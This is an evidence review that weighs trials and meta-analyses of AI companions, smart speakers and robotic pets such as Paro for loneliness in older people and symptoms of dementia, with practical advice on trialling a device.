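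BOCCO emo mostly relayed messages from people. When a participant spoke to it, the recording went to a trained operator, who wrote a reply for the robot to read aloud. Operators worked around the clock, so participants could get an answer at any hour. Relatives could also type messages on a phone for the robot to speak. Only the daily quizzes, seasonal topics and reminders about pills, meals and appointments came from a program. Participants exchanged messages with the robot 5.5 times a day on average, and half of them did so about four times a day or less.

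Loneliness fell by 3.7 points on the UCLA scale in the robot group and by 0.6 points in the control group. The difference of 3.1 points has a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.4 to 5.9, and the effect size is small, at about 0.28. The difference was less than half the 7 points the researchers had planned the trial around, a figure they considered meaningful and took from an earlier trial of Paro. To explain the smaller effect, they suggest that Japanese people may be more reserved about negative feelings, or that robots may have a larger effect in care homes than in private homes.

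Well-being also improved a little, by 1.9 points more than in the control group on a 25-point scale. The groups did not clearly differ in depression, self-rated health or how often people laughed. Contact with friends and relatives stayed at about 37 occasions a month in both. So the robot seems to have eased loneliness without changing how often people saw or phoned anyone.

The trial has some of the usual weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had a robot, and staff of SECOM, one of the companies that provided the service, handed out the questionnaires when they installed and collected it. Nobody measured whether the benefit lasted after the robot was taken away. A bigger problem for a buyer is that human operators were involved in the conversations. One 90-year-old woman said that talking to a robot can feel mechanical but that BOCCO was like talking with a person, and in a sense she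 was talking with one. The researchers argue that the result probably applies to fully automated robots too, because users of those make similar comments. This argument is weak, because similar comments don't show similar effects, and they also suggest that the operators may have helped. Anyone buying a robot because of this trial should ask whether it comes with operators.

*Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026) reanalysed the same data to see who had improved most. By then the control group had also used the robot, so the analysis could pool 67 people. Loneliness fell by an average of only 2.6 points while people had the robot, but individual changes ranged from an 18-point fall to a 13-point rise. The robot may not have caused all of these changes.

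People who had less contact with family and friends beforehand improved more. Each step down a three-step scale, from at least four contacts a week to less than one, was associated with an extra drop of about two points. This is plausible but not yet a sound basis for choosing users, because the analysis has no control group and the interval around the estimate only just excludes zero. The paper also reports that, after adjustment for other characteristics, the group that got the robot first improved less than the other group. However, the published averages imply that it improved more, by about 3.7 points against 1.5. Adjustment alone does not easily explain this discrepancy.

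### Korean robots and the Hyodol doll

Another controlled study, *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026), comes from South Korea. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, it followed 60 older people who lived alone. For two months, 30 had an AI care robot and 30 did not. Loneliness, social isolation and depression all improved more in the robot group. In interviews, users described emotional company, a return to routine and more confidence in their own abilities. The drop in isolation contrasts with the Tokyo result, where contact with other people did not change. But the review doesn't report how large the improvements were or how the researchers decided who got a robot. An agency should check the full paper for both before relying on the result.

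Lim (2023), in *Effects of a cognitive-based intervention program using social robot PIO*, also studied Koreans living alone, comparing 31 people in a robot group with 33 in a control group, without random assignment. The robot group attended 12 sessions of 50 minutes over six weeks at senior welfare centres, in groups of up to ten. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* reports that loneliness improved. The robot led storytelling and gymnastics, but going out twice a week to do these things with other people might well make someone less lonely without a robot. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a robot kept at home by someone who lives alone.

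The largest study of Hyodol, *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, comes closer to that situation. It followed 278 users in rural and medically underserved areas for about six months. Four in five had lost a spouse, 93% lived alone, and half had no formal education. Their average score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale fell from 44.0 to 41.3.

That fall of 2.7 points is similar to the difference in Tokyo, but this study had no control group. The users were also receiving home care and had video interviews about their mental health during the study. They first answered the questions between December and March and again between July and November, so the season may have played a part. Selection may also have affected the result, because the study included only people who had agreed to remote mental healthcare. The number at high risk of depression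 dropped from 92 to 51, which is impressive if Hyodol caused it, but any of these factors could have contributed.

The users who most often chatted freely with Hyodol, a talking doll, had the largest improvement in depressive symptoms. Talking may have helped, but people may also talk more as their mood improves. A later Hyodol study, which the scoping review summarises, sorted users into three types by how they used the doll. Loneliness fell in some groups, but the changes were not statistically significant.

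### Smart speakers and chatbots

Some evidence also supports smart speakers. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a University of Nebraska-Lincoln study of 34 people over 50 who lived alone. They were asked to use an Amazon Echo for at least half an hour a day, for greetings, jokes, games, meditation or calls, and had help getting started. Loneliness fell slightly over three months, and more so among people whose Echo had a screen for video calls.

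The scoping review adds two larger or more structured studies. Among 291 older people living alone, those who often used a smart speaker had become less lonely two months later. As with Hyodol, frequent users may differ from other people in ways unrelated to the speaker. In the other study, 50 people with chronic pain used voice-assistant routines twice a day for 12 weeks, and loneliness fell significantly in the group with an enhanced version. Both groups had a voice assistant, so this study can't show whether having one is better than having none.

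Results for chatbots are mixed. The same review reports that loneliness and anxiety fell among 120 people living alone who used an AI voice chatbot for three months. It also describes 110 people living alone who spent eight weeks using a chatbot meant to prevent dementia. Those who felt the chatbot had more social presence coped better with relationships, but the effect on isolation was not significant.

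The University of New South Wales in Sydney reports that loneliness fell by 16% over five weeks in a pilot with 12 care-home residents who talked to an AI companion called Viv. People with dementia had helped to design Viv. One resident with dementia talked to it for up to two hours at a time about her traumatic childhood and her mother's death, often repeating the story. Several others made it clear that they preferred real people, and hearing problems and language barriers got in the way. Suraj Samtani, the psychologist who wrote the university's account, mentions no control group and does not name the loneliness scale. With 12 people, large changes in one or two could produce much of the 16% fall. Samtani calls the study a small pilot and asks for a larger randomized trial. The results justify that trial, but they do not justify buying a system for someone living at home.

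Improving a robot's conversation does not necessarily make it better company. The scoping review describes a companion robot that researchers refined with GPT-4o, a large language model. Its replies came faster and users found it more natural to talk to, but their ratings of its companionship hardly changed. The earlier complaints about slow replies and shallow conversation came from participants in London and Osaka in an acceptability study, *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026). The London group tried the robot in focus groups, and the Osaka group lived with it for a week. The study concluded that the robot may be acceptable as low-intensity support for some people, provided that they can control and adjust it, but it did not test whether anyone became less lonely.

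### Why two pooled analyses seem to disagree

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of separate studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025), a meta-analysis of social robots and voice assistants, concluded that they reduce loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) included only randomized trials and concluded that the evidence does not support an effect, even though its average effect was larger. Negative effect sizes mean less loneliness.

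| | Mehrabi and Ghezelbash | Gou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that measured loneliness | 19, of which 8 had control groups | 3, all randomized |
| People in those studies | 1,083 | 190 |
| Average effect size | −0.59 | −0.67 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.92 to −0.26 | −2.57 to 1.23 |

The two analyses differ mainly in how uncertain their averages are. A confidence interval comes from this formula:

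interval = average ± multiplier × standard error

The standard error is larger when studies are few, small or inconsistent. It is 0.15 for Mehrabi and Ghezelbash. For Gou and colleagues, whose three trials' results varied widely, the interval implies a standard error of about 0.44. Gou and colleagues also used a cautious method that raises the multiplier from the usual 1.96 to about 4.3 when there are only three trials. Their interval therefore extends 4.3 × 0.44, or about 1.9, on either side of −0.67. With the usual multiplier, it would run from about −1.5 to 0.2 and still include zero.

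On the UCLA scale, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval from −2.57 to 1.23 runs from a 26-point fall in loneliness to a 12-point rise. No buyer should expect either extreme. The interval is so wide that these three trials cannot show whether companions help a great deal, do nothing or make people lonelier. A salesperson who quotes only the −0.67 is hiding this uncertainty. The result also doesn't prove that companions don't work, though Gou and colleagues come close to treating it as proof when they suggest reasons why AI fails to reduce loneliness.

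The three trials are barely relevant to a healthy widow living at home. One tested Paro in groups of people with mild dementia in Taiwan, another tested a robot in care homes, and the third was the chronic-pain study in which both groups used a voice assistant. The Tokyo trial is not among the three, perhaps because people rather than AI wrote the robot's replies.

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash have a narrower interval because they included more studies, many of them weaker. Eleven of the 19 had no control group. Their average effect was only −0.40, against −0.88 for the eight with control groups, although uncontrolled studies might be expected to exaggerate the benefit. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash conclude that more rigorous studies find stronger effects, but the difference may be due to where the studies took place. Seven of the eight controlled studies were in nursing homes, dementia care or a hospital,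 and the one about robotic cats in a Turkish hospital found a very large effect. The only controlled study of people in their own homes tested the robot PIO and appears to be Lim's. The controlled average is also uncertain, because its interval reaches almost to zero. The paper prints the upper end as 0.042, which is probably missing a minus sign.

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash also found that robots reduced loneliness less in people's own homes than in nursing homes or other institutions, with an effect size about 0.4 smaller. They found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, which would make the average too favourable. They play this down because a robot is unlikely to make people much lonelier, but the missing studies may have found no effect.

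There was no clear difference between robotic pets, humanoid robots and voice assistants. However, the interval for voice assistants compared with pets runs from about −1 to 1, which is too wide to show that the cheapest device is as good as the others.

A third analysis, *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026), covers only older people without cognitive impairment, the relevant group here, but has the weakest comparison. Across ten studies, loneliness improved by 0.35 between the first test and the second, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. There were too few good comparison groups to estimate how much of that improvement would have happened anyway. None of the 17 studies in the review used assessors who were unaware of the treatment, and none measured social isolation with a validated scale. Only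 one used a large language model, so the review provides very little evidence about the chatbots on sale now. Improvement was larger with robots than with speakers and chatbots (0.48 against 0.27), but the intervals overlap.

For a person living alone, the three-point difference in Tokyo is a better guide than any of these averages, though it may still overestimate the effect of a robot without operators.

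A much larger test should have finished by now. Huang, Qie and Sun (2025) registered a trial at Peking University, *AI companion and the mental health of the elderly*, with about 400 older people in villages in Jiangsu Province. Whole villages would be randomly assigned to use an AI companion or go without one from January to June 2026. Participants with the companion would be encouraged to talk to it at least once a day, and everyone would answer an eight-question version of the UCLA scale before and after. In October 2026 the registry listed no results, and nobody had updated the entry since December 2025. The entry does not give the number of villages, which will matter as much as the number of people when the results are interpreted, because neighbours share the same local events and talk to each other.

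### A companion or another person?

Most families could instead arrange more human contact. The most direct comparison of the two so far involved students, not older adults. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Every day for two weeks, they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

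The students who talked to Sam felt less negative afterwards than those who wrote in the journal, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to respond with care when they were texting a person, and Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, thinks being able to give something back may be what AI companions lack. Some Hyodol users do look after the doll in play, knitting clothes for it or tucking it in at night, but nobody has tested whether this has the same effect as giving something back to a person.

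The experiment has weak points. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the students paired with a person had first met that person briefly face to face, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The same review describes other experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, though some of that relief was temporary. Older people, too, can probably feel better after a chat without being less lonely two weeks later.

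The experiment's ranking of a person above a chatbot may not apply to older people who live alone. A first-year student lives among hundreds of possible friends, and a text to a classmate can lead to coffee the next day. An 84-year-old widow who can't drive has fewer such chances, and a stranger cannot replace the husband she lost. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, suggests that AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people such as older adults. Her guess is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. It is just as possible that a human voice matters more to someone who rarely hears one.

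Using AI for practical tasks can also displace small human contacts. Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had people give up general AI assistants for two weeks. Their loneliness fell slightly compared with a control group, and they reported asking other people for help they would normally have sought from AI. Most had been using AI for practical tasks rather than company. A widower who asks a speaker how to descale the kettle has one less reason to ring his sister. He can still have the speaker, but his family might encourage him to phone them with some of his questions.

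A fairer test would compare AI companions for older adults with regular calls from trained laypeople, which need only an ordinary phone and no professional. Satake and colleagues cite HEAL-HOA, a randomized trial published in 2024 in which laypeople phoned low-income older adults during the Covid-19 pandemic. The callers used behavioural activation, a method that helps people plan and do rewarding things. But neither Satake and colleagues nor Gou and colleagues describe a trial comparing an AI companion with such calls, and the Tokyo control group got nothing, so it is unknown whether a companion is better or worse than a weekly call. The Tokyo trial arguably tested a calling service as much as it tested robots, since trained people listened and replied. The present evidence does not justify replacing an agency's existing volunteer callers with devices.

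### What the studies say about widowed people

Many participants in these studies were probably widowed, but the Tokyo trial, the six-month Hyodol study and the three pooled analyses give no separate results for widowed people. The Tokyo researchers recorded only whether people were married. Of the 68 who finished, 63 were not, and they could have been widowed, divorced or never married. Murayama and Takase found no difference between married and unmarried participants, but with so few married people they were very unlikely to detect one.

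The Hyodol figures are the closest available evidence because they come mostly from widowed people, but they have no control group. They also combine people widowed recently with people widowed longer ago, even though the recently widowed often become less lonely with or without a doll.

Individual accounts can show what having a companion is like. A 77-year-old woman in the Tokyo trial, who had recently lost her husband, found the robot's daily conversations encouraging. Her account is credible, but she can't know how she would have felt after the same four weeks without the robot, and people had written its replies. The published comments from that trial are also a favourable selection. Only 26 of the 34 users reported being satisfied, yet all four themes the researchers drew from the comments are benefits. A family considering a companion would learn more from the eight users who did not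 report being satisfied.

### Choosing by what the person needs

No type of device has clearly outperformed the others, so it makes sense to start with what the person lacks. Someone who wants conversation needs a different device from someone who forgets to eat lunch, and the evidence for each device is different.

If the person wants someone to talk to, a regular call or visit is the first thing to try, if anyone can provide one. An AI companion is a more reasonable choice when there are few people to ask or when the worst hours are at night. The Tokyo data and a survey in Guangzhou support this. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or older, of whom 168 used AI for company. The users were less lonely than the non-users, and the gap was more than twice as large among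 people with few human contacts as among people with many. The survey was done only once, so it can't show that AI caused the difference. People who manage to use a chatbot may have been less lonely to begin with.

It is worth having the person talk to the device for half an hour, on a subject they care about, before paying for a year of it. The conversation should show whether they can hear the device, whether it interrupts, and whether they get tired of waiting for replies. One participant left the Tokyo trial because of a hearing problem. The person should also be able to silence the device without help, and someone has to be available for technical problems. In interviews that the scoping review summarises, low-income older people who lived alone had good experiences with a conversational agent partly because they had technical help and free access.

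For a person without a daily routine, reminders and activities may matter more than chat. A 72-year-old man in the Tokyo trial already knew his schedule but still found the robot's reminders helpful. Hyodol users' scores for taking medication as prescribed rose from 11.2 to 12.2 out of 20, again without a control group. Gou and colleagues found that AI programmes built around mental exercises reduced depressive symptoms, with an effect size of −0.40, while those built around companionship had an average effect close to zero (−0.07). Some of these programmes were for people with cognitive impairment, so the comparison is only a rough guide for others. Still, if the main trouble is low mood and too little to do, a class or structured programme has better evidence behind it than a robot that mainly chats. A smart speaker can handle simple reminders, and a family can try one before getting a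 robot.

A device with a screen is the obvious choice for someone who wants to see more of their family. In the Nebraska study, a man in his sixties with mild cognitive impairment used his Echo to call a niece he had not seen for a long time. Bennett quotes the lead researcher recalling how his face lit up. Much of the value of that call came from the niece, so a device is less useful without a relative to talk to. The Tokyo robot also carried messages from relatives, but contact with other people did not increase. Before buying a device for this purpose, relatives should agree on who will call and on which days, and try keeping to that schedule by phone for a few weeks.

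A person who might fall needs an alarm that they can use from the bathroom floor and that reaches someone who will come, even if they also have a companion robot. The main Tokyo results cover loneliness, mood, health and social contact, but not falls or how quickly help arrived. Some companions monitor users for signs of trouble, but this produces false alarms. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* tested whether data from Hyodol could identify users at risk of depression. The method identified most of those at risk but also flagged many who were not, which could mean extra costs and unnecessary follow-up. An agency that wants such alerts needs staff to check them.

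## Choosing a robotic pet for a person with dementia

Families and care homes usually buy a robotic pet for someone with dementia to ease symptoms such as agitation, anxiety, apathy or low mood, and only partly to relieve loneliness. Care staff find these symptoms hard to manage, and doctors often prescribe psychotropic drugs first, despite their side effects and uncertain benefit. A soft animal that reacts to stroking is an appealing alternative. Most trials have used Paro, a robotic seal. The largest of these also gave some residents the same seal with its robotics switched off, a comparison few other trials have made.

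### The switched-off seal

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of 415 people with dementia, about 85 years old on average, in 28 care facilities around Brisbane, Australia. The researchers randomly assigned nine facilities to Paro, the robotic seal, ten to the same seal switched off, and nine to usual care. They assigned whole facilities because residents of the same building might have picked up each other's seals.

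On three afternoons a week for 10 weeks, a research assistant handed the seal to each resident with a short scripted introduction, left them to do what they liked with it, and collected it 15 minutes later. Earlier studies had used a helper to encourage people, which made it hard to tell whether the robot or the helper caused any effect.

A Paro session involves a visitor, a break in the afternoon, something soft to hold, and a machine that moves and makes sounds. Usual care includes none of these, so if residents do better with Paro than with usual care, any of them could be the reason. The switched-off seal came with the same visits, script and fur, so any difference in results between the two seals must come from chance or from the robotics, which is what a buyer pays thousands of pounds for. A switched-off Paro is only a rough substitute for a toy from a shop, which may be lighter and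 less lifelike.

### What the robotics added

Assistants filmed each resident for half an hour at five points in the study. For residents given either seal, the first 15 minutes were filmed before the session and the next 15 during it. Coders measured how much of the time residents showed each behaviour or emotion, and the researchers compared the changes between groups. Care staff also rated agitation on a questionnaire. The table shows the differences after 10 weeks with their 95% confidence intervals. Intervals that exclude zero are in bold.

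| Outcome | Paro minus switched-off seal | Paro minus usual care | Switched-off seal minus usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | **13.1 (9.1 to 17.1)** | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Positive talk | **3.6 (0.8 to 6.4)** | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Other positive behaviour toward the seal | 6.3 (−0.8 to 13.5) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | 0.8 (−0.2 to 1.7) | **1.1 (0.3 to 1.9)** | 0.3 (−0.5 to 1.1) |
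| Neutral expression | 0.5 (−1.9 to 2.9) | **−3.1 (−5.7 to −0.5)** | **−3.6 (−5.9 to −1.3)** |
| Reduction in agitation, on video | 1.3 (−1.7 to 4.2) | **3.3 (0.9 to 5.8)** | 2.1 (−0.5 to 4.6) |
| Agitation score, rated by staff | −1.0 (−5.8 to 3.8) | −1.9 (−5.8 to 2.0) | −0.9 (−5.9 to 4.1) |

Paro clearly did better than the switched-off seal only on engagement. Residents looked at it more (effect size 0.61) and talked more (effect size 0.29). People naturally look at something that moves and cries, and looking at it doesn't mean they feel better. Still, residents otherwise spent much of their time sitting, lying down, asleep or walking about aimlessly, so a few minutes of interest may be worthwhile.

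A direct comparison showed no clear difference in pleasure between Paro and the switched-off seal. Compared with usual care, Paro increased pleasure slightly (effect size 0.20), while the switched-off seal had no clear effect. A salesperson could truthfully cite only the comparisons with usual care, and most listeners would conclude that the robotics made the difference, which the trial did not show.

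Part of the early response to Paro was probably novelty. In the first week, residents showed more pleasure with Paro than with the switched-off seal (effect size 0.59). By week 5, the gap had shrunk from 5.5 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

Both seals reduced the time residents spent with a neutral expression by about the same small amount. The visit, or having something soft to hold, seems to have been enough to produce this effect. Five weeks after the sessions ended, Moyle and colleagues found little sign of lasting benefit from either seal.

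Anger also rose more with Paro than with usual care in weeks 1 and 5, and more than with the switched-off seal in week 5. The videos showed that a small group of residents accounted for most of it. They got angry when the session interrupted something they were doing, when other residents kept handling Paro, or when someone took it away, but not at the seal itself. A care home can prevent much of this, but Moyle and colleagues list anger as a possible adverse effect.

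### Why the agitation results disagree

In video recordings, agitation fell slightly more with Paro than with usual care (effect size 0.12). Staff ratings showed no difference between any of the groups. Both results could be right, because the video covered 15 minutes with a seal in the room, while the staff ratings covered the previous two weeks. Paro may calm a person while they stroke it without making them less restless later that night.

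The staff ratings are also poor data. Many staff did not fill in the questionnaire, and the published changes in ratings cover only 209 of the 415 residents. Where a later score was missing, the researchers used the last one available, which makes real changes harder to detect. Residents averaged only about 30 at the start, on a scale from 14 to 70, so there was limited room for improvement.

The trial's registration, ANZCTR's *Effect of an interactive therapeutic robotic animal on engagement, mood states, agitation* (2014), shows that the researchers planned to recruit enough people to detect a 25% fall in agitation, which would be about 7 points on the staff scale. The largest fall within the interval for Paro against usual care is 5.8 points, so to the extent that the ratings can be trusted, they are evidence against a benefit as large as the one the trial was planned to detect.

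### Severity, movement and cost

Three later papers used data from the same trial. *Does Cognitive Impairment and Agitation in Dementia Influence Intervention Effectiveness?* (Jones, Moyle and colleagues, 2018) examined the 138 people in the Paro group and recommended Paro only for those with low to moderate agitation. The strongest link it found was that the people who were most agitated at the start were also most agitated after 10 weeks. This would be expected even without a robot, and the analysis had no comparison group. If the analysis replaced missing scores with earlier ones, the link would have looked even stronger. The other links were weak, and severity at the start apparently explained 8% or less of the variation in how people responded. Caution is still sensible with a very agitated person, but the study does not show that Paro fails for them.

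Evidence is mixed on whether the severity of dementia predicts how a person will respond to a robotic pet. Jones and colleagues found that people with milder impairment took more pleasure in Paro, but in a trial of cheaper robotic cats and dogs, people with moderate or severe dementia interacted with the pets more often. A family will probably learn more from trying a pet for a few sessions than from knowing the stage of the disease.

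In *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2018), residents wore an armband that recorded movement and sleep. After 10 weeks, average daytime steps had fallen from 323 to 156 in the Paro group and risen from 386 to 487 with usual care, so the changes differed by about 269 steps. The researchers treated the drop in the Paro group as a possible sign of less agitation, which would be a benefit because restless wandering can exhaust or injure people. But they acknowledged that movement is generally good for health and that they did not know what residents were doing when they moved. Many residents took the armbands off or lost them, and only 175 of the 415 wore them long enough for the daytime analysis.

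Average sleep at night fell from 7.1 hours to 6.5 in the Paro group and barely changed in the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant, so it isn't good evidence of harm. The paper states that all the Paro group's averages moved in the hoped-for direction, but its own sleep figures contradict this.

*The cost effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal* (Mervin, Moyle and colleagues, 2018) put the extra cost over usual care at $50.47 per resident for Paro and $37.26 for the switched-off seal, presumably in Australian dollars. Each one-point fall in staff-rated agitation therefore cost $13.01 with Paro and $12.85 with the switched-off seal. The paper concluded that both were good value compared with group activities or sensory treatments, and that the switched-off seal was slightly better value than Paro.

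These prices per point are uncertain. They imply falls of 3.9 and 2.9 points compared with usual care, which match the unadjusted changes among the 209 residents with staff ratings. Neither fall was statistically significant, so the true benefit could be zero, which would make a price per point meaningless. A figure near $50 per resident also makes sense only if many people share a robot over several years, whereas a daughter who buys one for her mother pays the full price for one user.

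### Pain, loneliness and use at home

People with advanced dementia often can't describe their pain, so a way to ease it without drugs would be valuable. In *The Effect of Using PARO for People Living With Dementia*, Pu, Moyle and colleagues (2020) tested Paro with 43 people who had dementia and chronic pain. Half an hour with Paro, five days a week for six weeks, lowered observed pain by about half a point compared with usual care. Residents also took fewer as-needed drugs.

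Staff ratings of pain, agitation, anxiety and depression did not differ between the groups, and neither did regular medication. The trial did not compare Paro with a switched-off seal, so a soft toy or the daily visit might have done as much. The larger Australian trial also found no difference in medication. Paro may distract someone from pain, but a person who seems to be in pain still needs a doctor to look for the cause.

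*A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People With Dementia* (Liang, Piroth and colleagues, 2017) studied 30 people in Auckland, New Zealand, who lived in the community and went to dementia day centres. Half had group sessions with Paro at the centre and a Paro at home for six weeks. At the centre, they smiled more than the control group (in 82% of observations against 57%) and talked more to staff. At home, the two groups did not clearly differ in agitation, other dementia symptoms, medication or stress hormones. The researchers had planned for only enough people to detect a very large effect, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

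Caregivers' accounts were more positive than the scores. Eight of the 14 caregivers interviewed thought Paro had improved the person's mood or behaviour. One gave her relative Paro in the mornings while getting ready for work, and found that her relative did not show the usual distress at being left alone. But two people would not use it at home or at the centre, another kept switching it off, and many caregivers felt they had to supervise. Every participant had a family caregiver, so the trial provides little evidence about people with dementia who have no one around.

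More worryingly, the Paro group's depression scores rose from 4.8 to 7.8 in the six weeks after the robots went back, while the control group's hardly changed. Scores had fallen in both groups during the previous six weeks. Liang and colleagues suggest that Paro had lifted people's mood and that losing it undid the benefit. But mood had improved at least as much without Paro, so the scores fit better with the loss itself doing harm. With 13 people in one group and 11 in the other, the rise may also be chance, but anyone who lends out robotic pets should still take it seriously.

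The main evidence on loneliness is a 2013 trial by Robinson and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues cite. Nursing-home residents who had Paro became less lonely than those who had standard care, and Paro gave people something to talk about. This comparison can't show whether a non-robotic object that people could gather around would have worked as well. The Australian trial did not measure loneliness. For a widow with dementia who mainly misses company, the case for Paro is therefore weaker than the number of Paro studies suggests.

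### What the newest pooled analysis adds

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) pooled 34 randomized trials of care robots. Some trials involved children with autism or humanoid robots, so the overall results are of little use for choosing a pet. The agitation result is more relevant because it comes from four trials, with 484 people, that all used Paro. The average effect size was 0.32 in Paro's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.71, which includes zero. An earlier analysis by Ong and colleagues, summarised in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, reported a similar average of 0.38 as significant, but it also included other robots and lifelike dolls.

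Kim and Jeon also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new setting, such as another care home that buys a Paro. The interval runs from −0.26 to 0.89, so that home might see a large benefit, no benefit, or somewhat more agitation.

The four pooled trials are not uniform. One contributed scores from an anxiety scale, and Kim and Jeon call that trial's published results ambiguous. For the Australian trial, they used the comparison with usual care, so the average can't show that a working Paro calms people more than a switched-off one.

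The broader category of dementia-related symptoms did improve significantly, with an effect size of 0.44 across six trials. But when Kim and Jeon repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different trial each time, the result was no longer significant in five of the six analyses. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low for these symptoms and very low for agitation, depression and quality of life. They conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use of care robots.

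More frequent sessions might help, but the latest trial is inconclusive. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) compared one hour of Paro a week with three hours a week in six Japanese group homes. Over a month, the burden that staff reported fell 3.3 points more with three weekly sessions than with one. The difference in residents' symptoms was not significant. The two groups started at quite different levels, the pandemic cut the trial short, and no group went without Paro. Shibata, who invented Paro, co-wrote the paper.

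### Paro or a cheap robotic cat

A Paro robotic seal cost £5,000 in 2022, while a Joy for All robotic cat or dog cost around £100 (Medical Xpress, 2022). A care home could buy about 50 of the cats or dogs for the price of one Paro, and a family that bought one would lose only about £100 if the person with dementia did not take to it.

There is less evidence for the cheap pets, but it is encouraging. Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues ran an eight-month randomized trial in eight care homes in Cornwall, England (*Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*). Residents with robotic cats and dogs had fewer symptoms such as delusions, anxiety, depression and apathy, and their behaviour disrupted staff less. Kim and Jeon calculate an effect size of 1.05 from this trial, the largest of the six they pooled. Bradwell and colleagues saw no sign that the effect was due only to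 novelty.

An effect that large from a £100 toy calls for some caution. The trial randomly assigned only eight homes, so ordinary differences between homes could have influenced the result. Staff also knew whether their residents had a pet. The comparison group had no pet, so it is unknown whether a plain stuffed cat would have done as well. Paro and the Joy for All pets were in separate trials with different residents, so the larger effect does not prove that the cat works better than the seal.

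Two recent news reports are also favourable. HealthDay's *Robotic pets help dementia patients recover and return home* (2026) reports that, in a trial sponsored by Sarasota Memorial Hospital in Florida, dementia patients with a robotic pet had shorter stays and returned to their own homes more often. That finding is useful for hospitals, but a frightened patient in a strange ward is in a very different situation from someone at home. According to Psychiatric News' *Robotic pets may improve positive affect in community dwelling older adults*, robotic cats and dogs seemed to increase positive feelings in a study of older adults living at home, though the benefits there are less clear than in residential care.

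Robotic pets avoid the infection risk that keeps real animals out of many care homes. Inoue and colleagues describe Paro as designed for places with strict hygiene rules. But robots also carry germs from hand to hand if residents share them, and a furry robot with a battery can't go through a hot wash. The low price of the robotic cats and dogs helps here, because each person can have their own. A care home that wants to share a Paro should get its infection-control staff to approve the cleaning instructions before buying it.

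For most families, it makes sense to try a soft toy first, then a cheap robotic cat or dog. The Australian results give little reason to start with Paro, the robotic seal. But some people who don't respond to a robotic cat will respond to a seal, perhaps because they know how a real cat should behave. A care home could borrow a Paro to see whether a resident responds to it.

### How to run a trial session

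The helper who offers the pet should be someone the user knows and is comfortable with. Inoue and colleagues had staff first say whether a resident disliked animals or plush toys, then watch how the resident reacted to Paro, and they excluded anyone who showed an aversion. A good time to offer the pet is when the user has nothing else to do, perhaps in the afternoon, when agitation often rises. The helper can put the pet within reach, introduce it in a sentence and ask whether the user would like to hold it. They should ask again at every session and accept a refusal.

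The helper can talk about pets the person used to have, as Liang and colleagues suggested in their instructions to families. But the person may then be enjoying the conversation rather than the robotic pet, so while the family is deciding whether to buy one, the helper should talk roughly the same amount each time.

A family can repeat the Australian comparison with one person by tossing a coin before each session to decide whether the robot will be on or off. Three 15-minute sessions a week for six weeks would give about nine sessions of each kind. A shorter trial might measure only the effect of novelty, which had largely worn off by week 5 in Australia. If a switched-off robot upsets the person, the family can use an ordinary soft toy instead.

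The helper should write down the following each time:

- what the person was doing beforehand, and whether they seemed restless
- whether the robot was on, and whether anyone had to prompt the person to use it
- roughly how long they looked at it, held it or talked to it
- any smiles, laughter, fear or anger
- how they reacted when it was time to stop, and how they were an hour later
- any drug given that day for pain or agitation

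A robotic pet that someone uses only when reminded won't help much while the caregiver is busy. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* reviews a study in which 80% of people with dementia used their robotic pet, but 35% of caregivers had to remind them to. People who find a robot useful may still not want to use one. In another study in the review, 62% found the robots useful, but only 29% would use one if they owned it.

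At the end, the family compares the sessions with the robot on and off. If the person enjoyed both equally, a soft toy is enough. If they clearly did better with the robot on in the last two weeks, it may be worth the money. A care home should also check whether nights and mealtimes have become calmer, since the staff ratings in Australia showed no effect beyond the session. Moyle and colleagues advise against using Paro to replace staff time and suggest using it when staff are unavoidably busy.

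### When to stop

The session should end at once if the person pushes the pet away, looks frightened or becomes angry. One participant in New Zealand was irritated by Paro's noises, so a quieter animal or a soft toy may be worth trying on another day. If the same thing happens again, the pet is wrong for that person. Liang and colleagues also cite a trial in which Paro seemed to increase irritability and other symptoms, so nobody should assume that more sessions will help.

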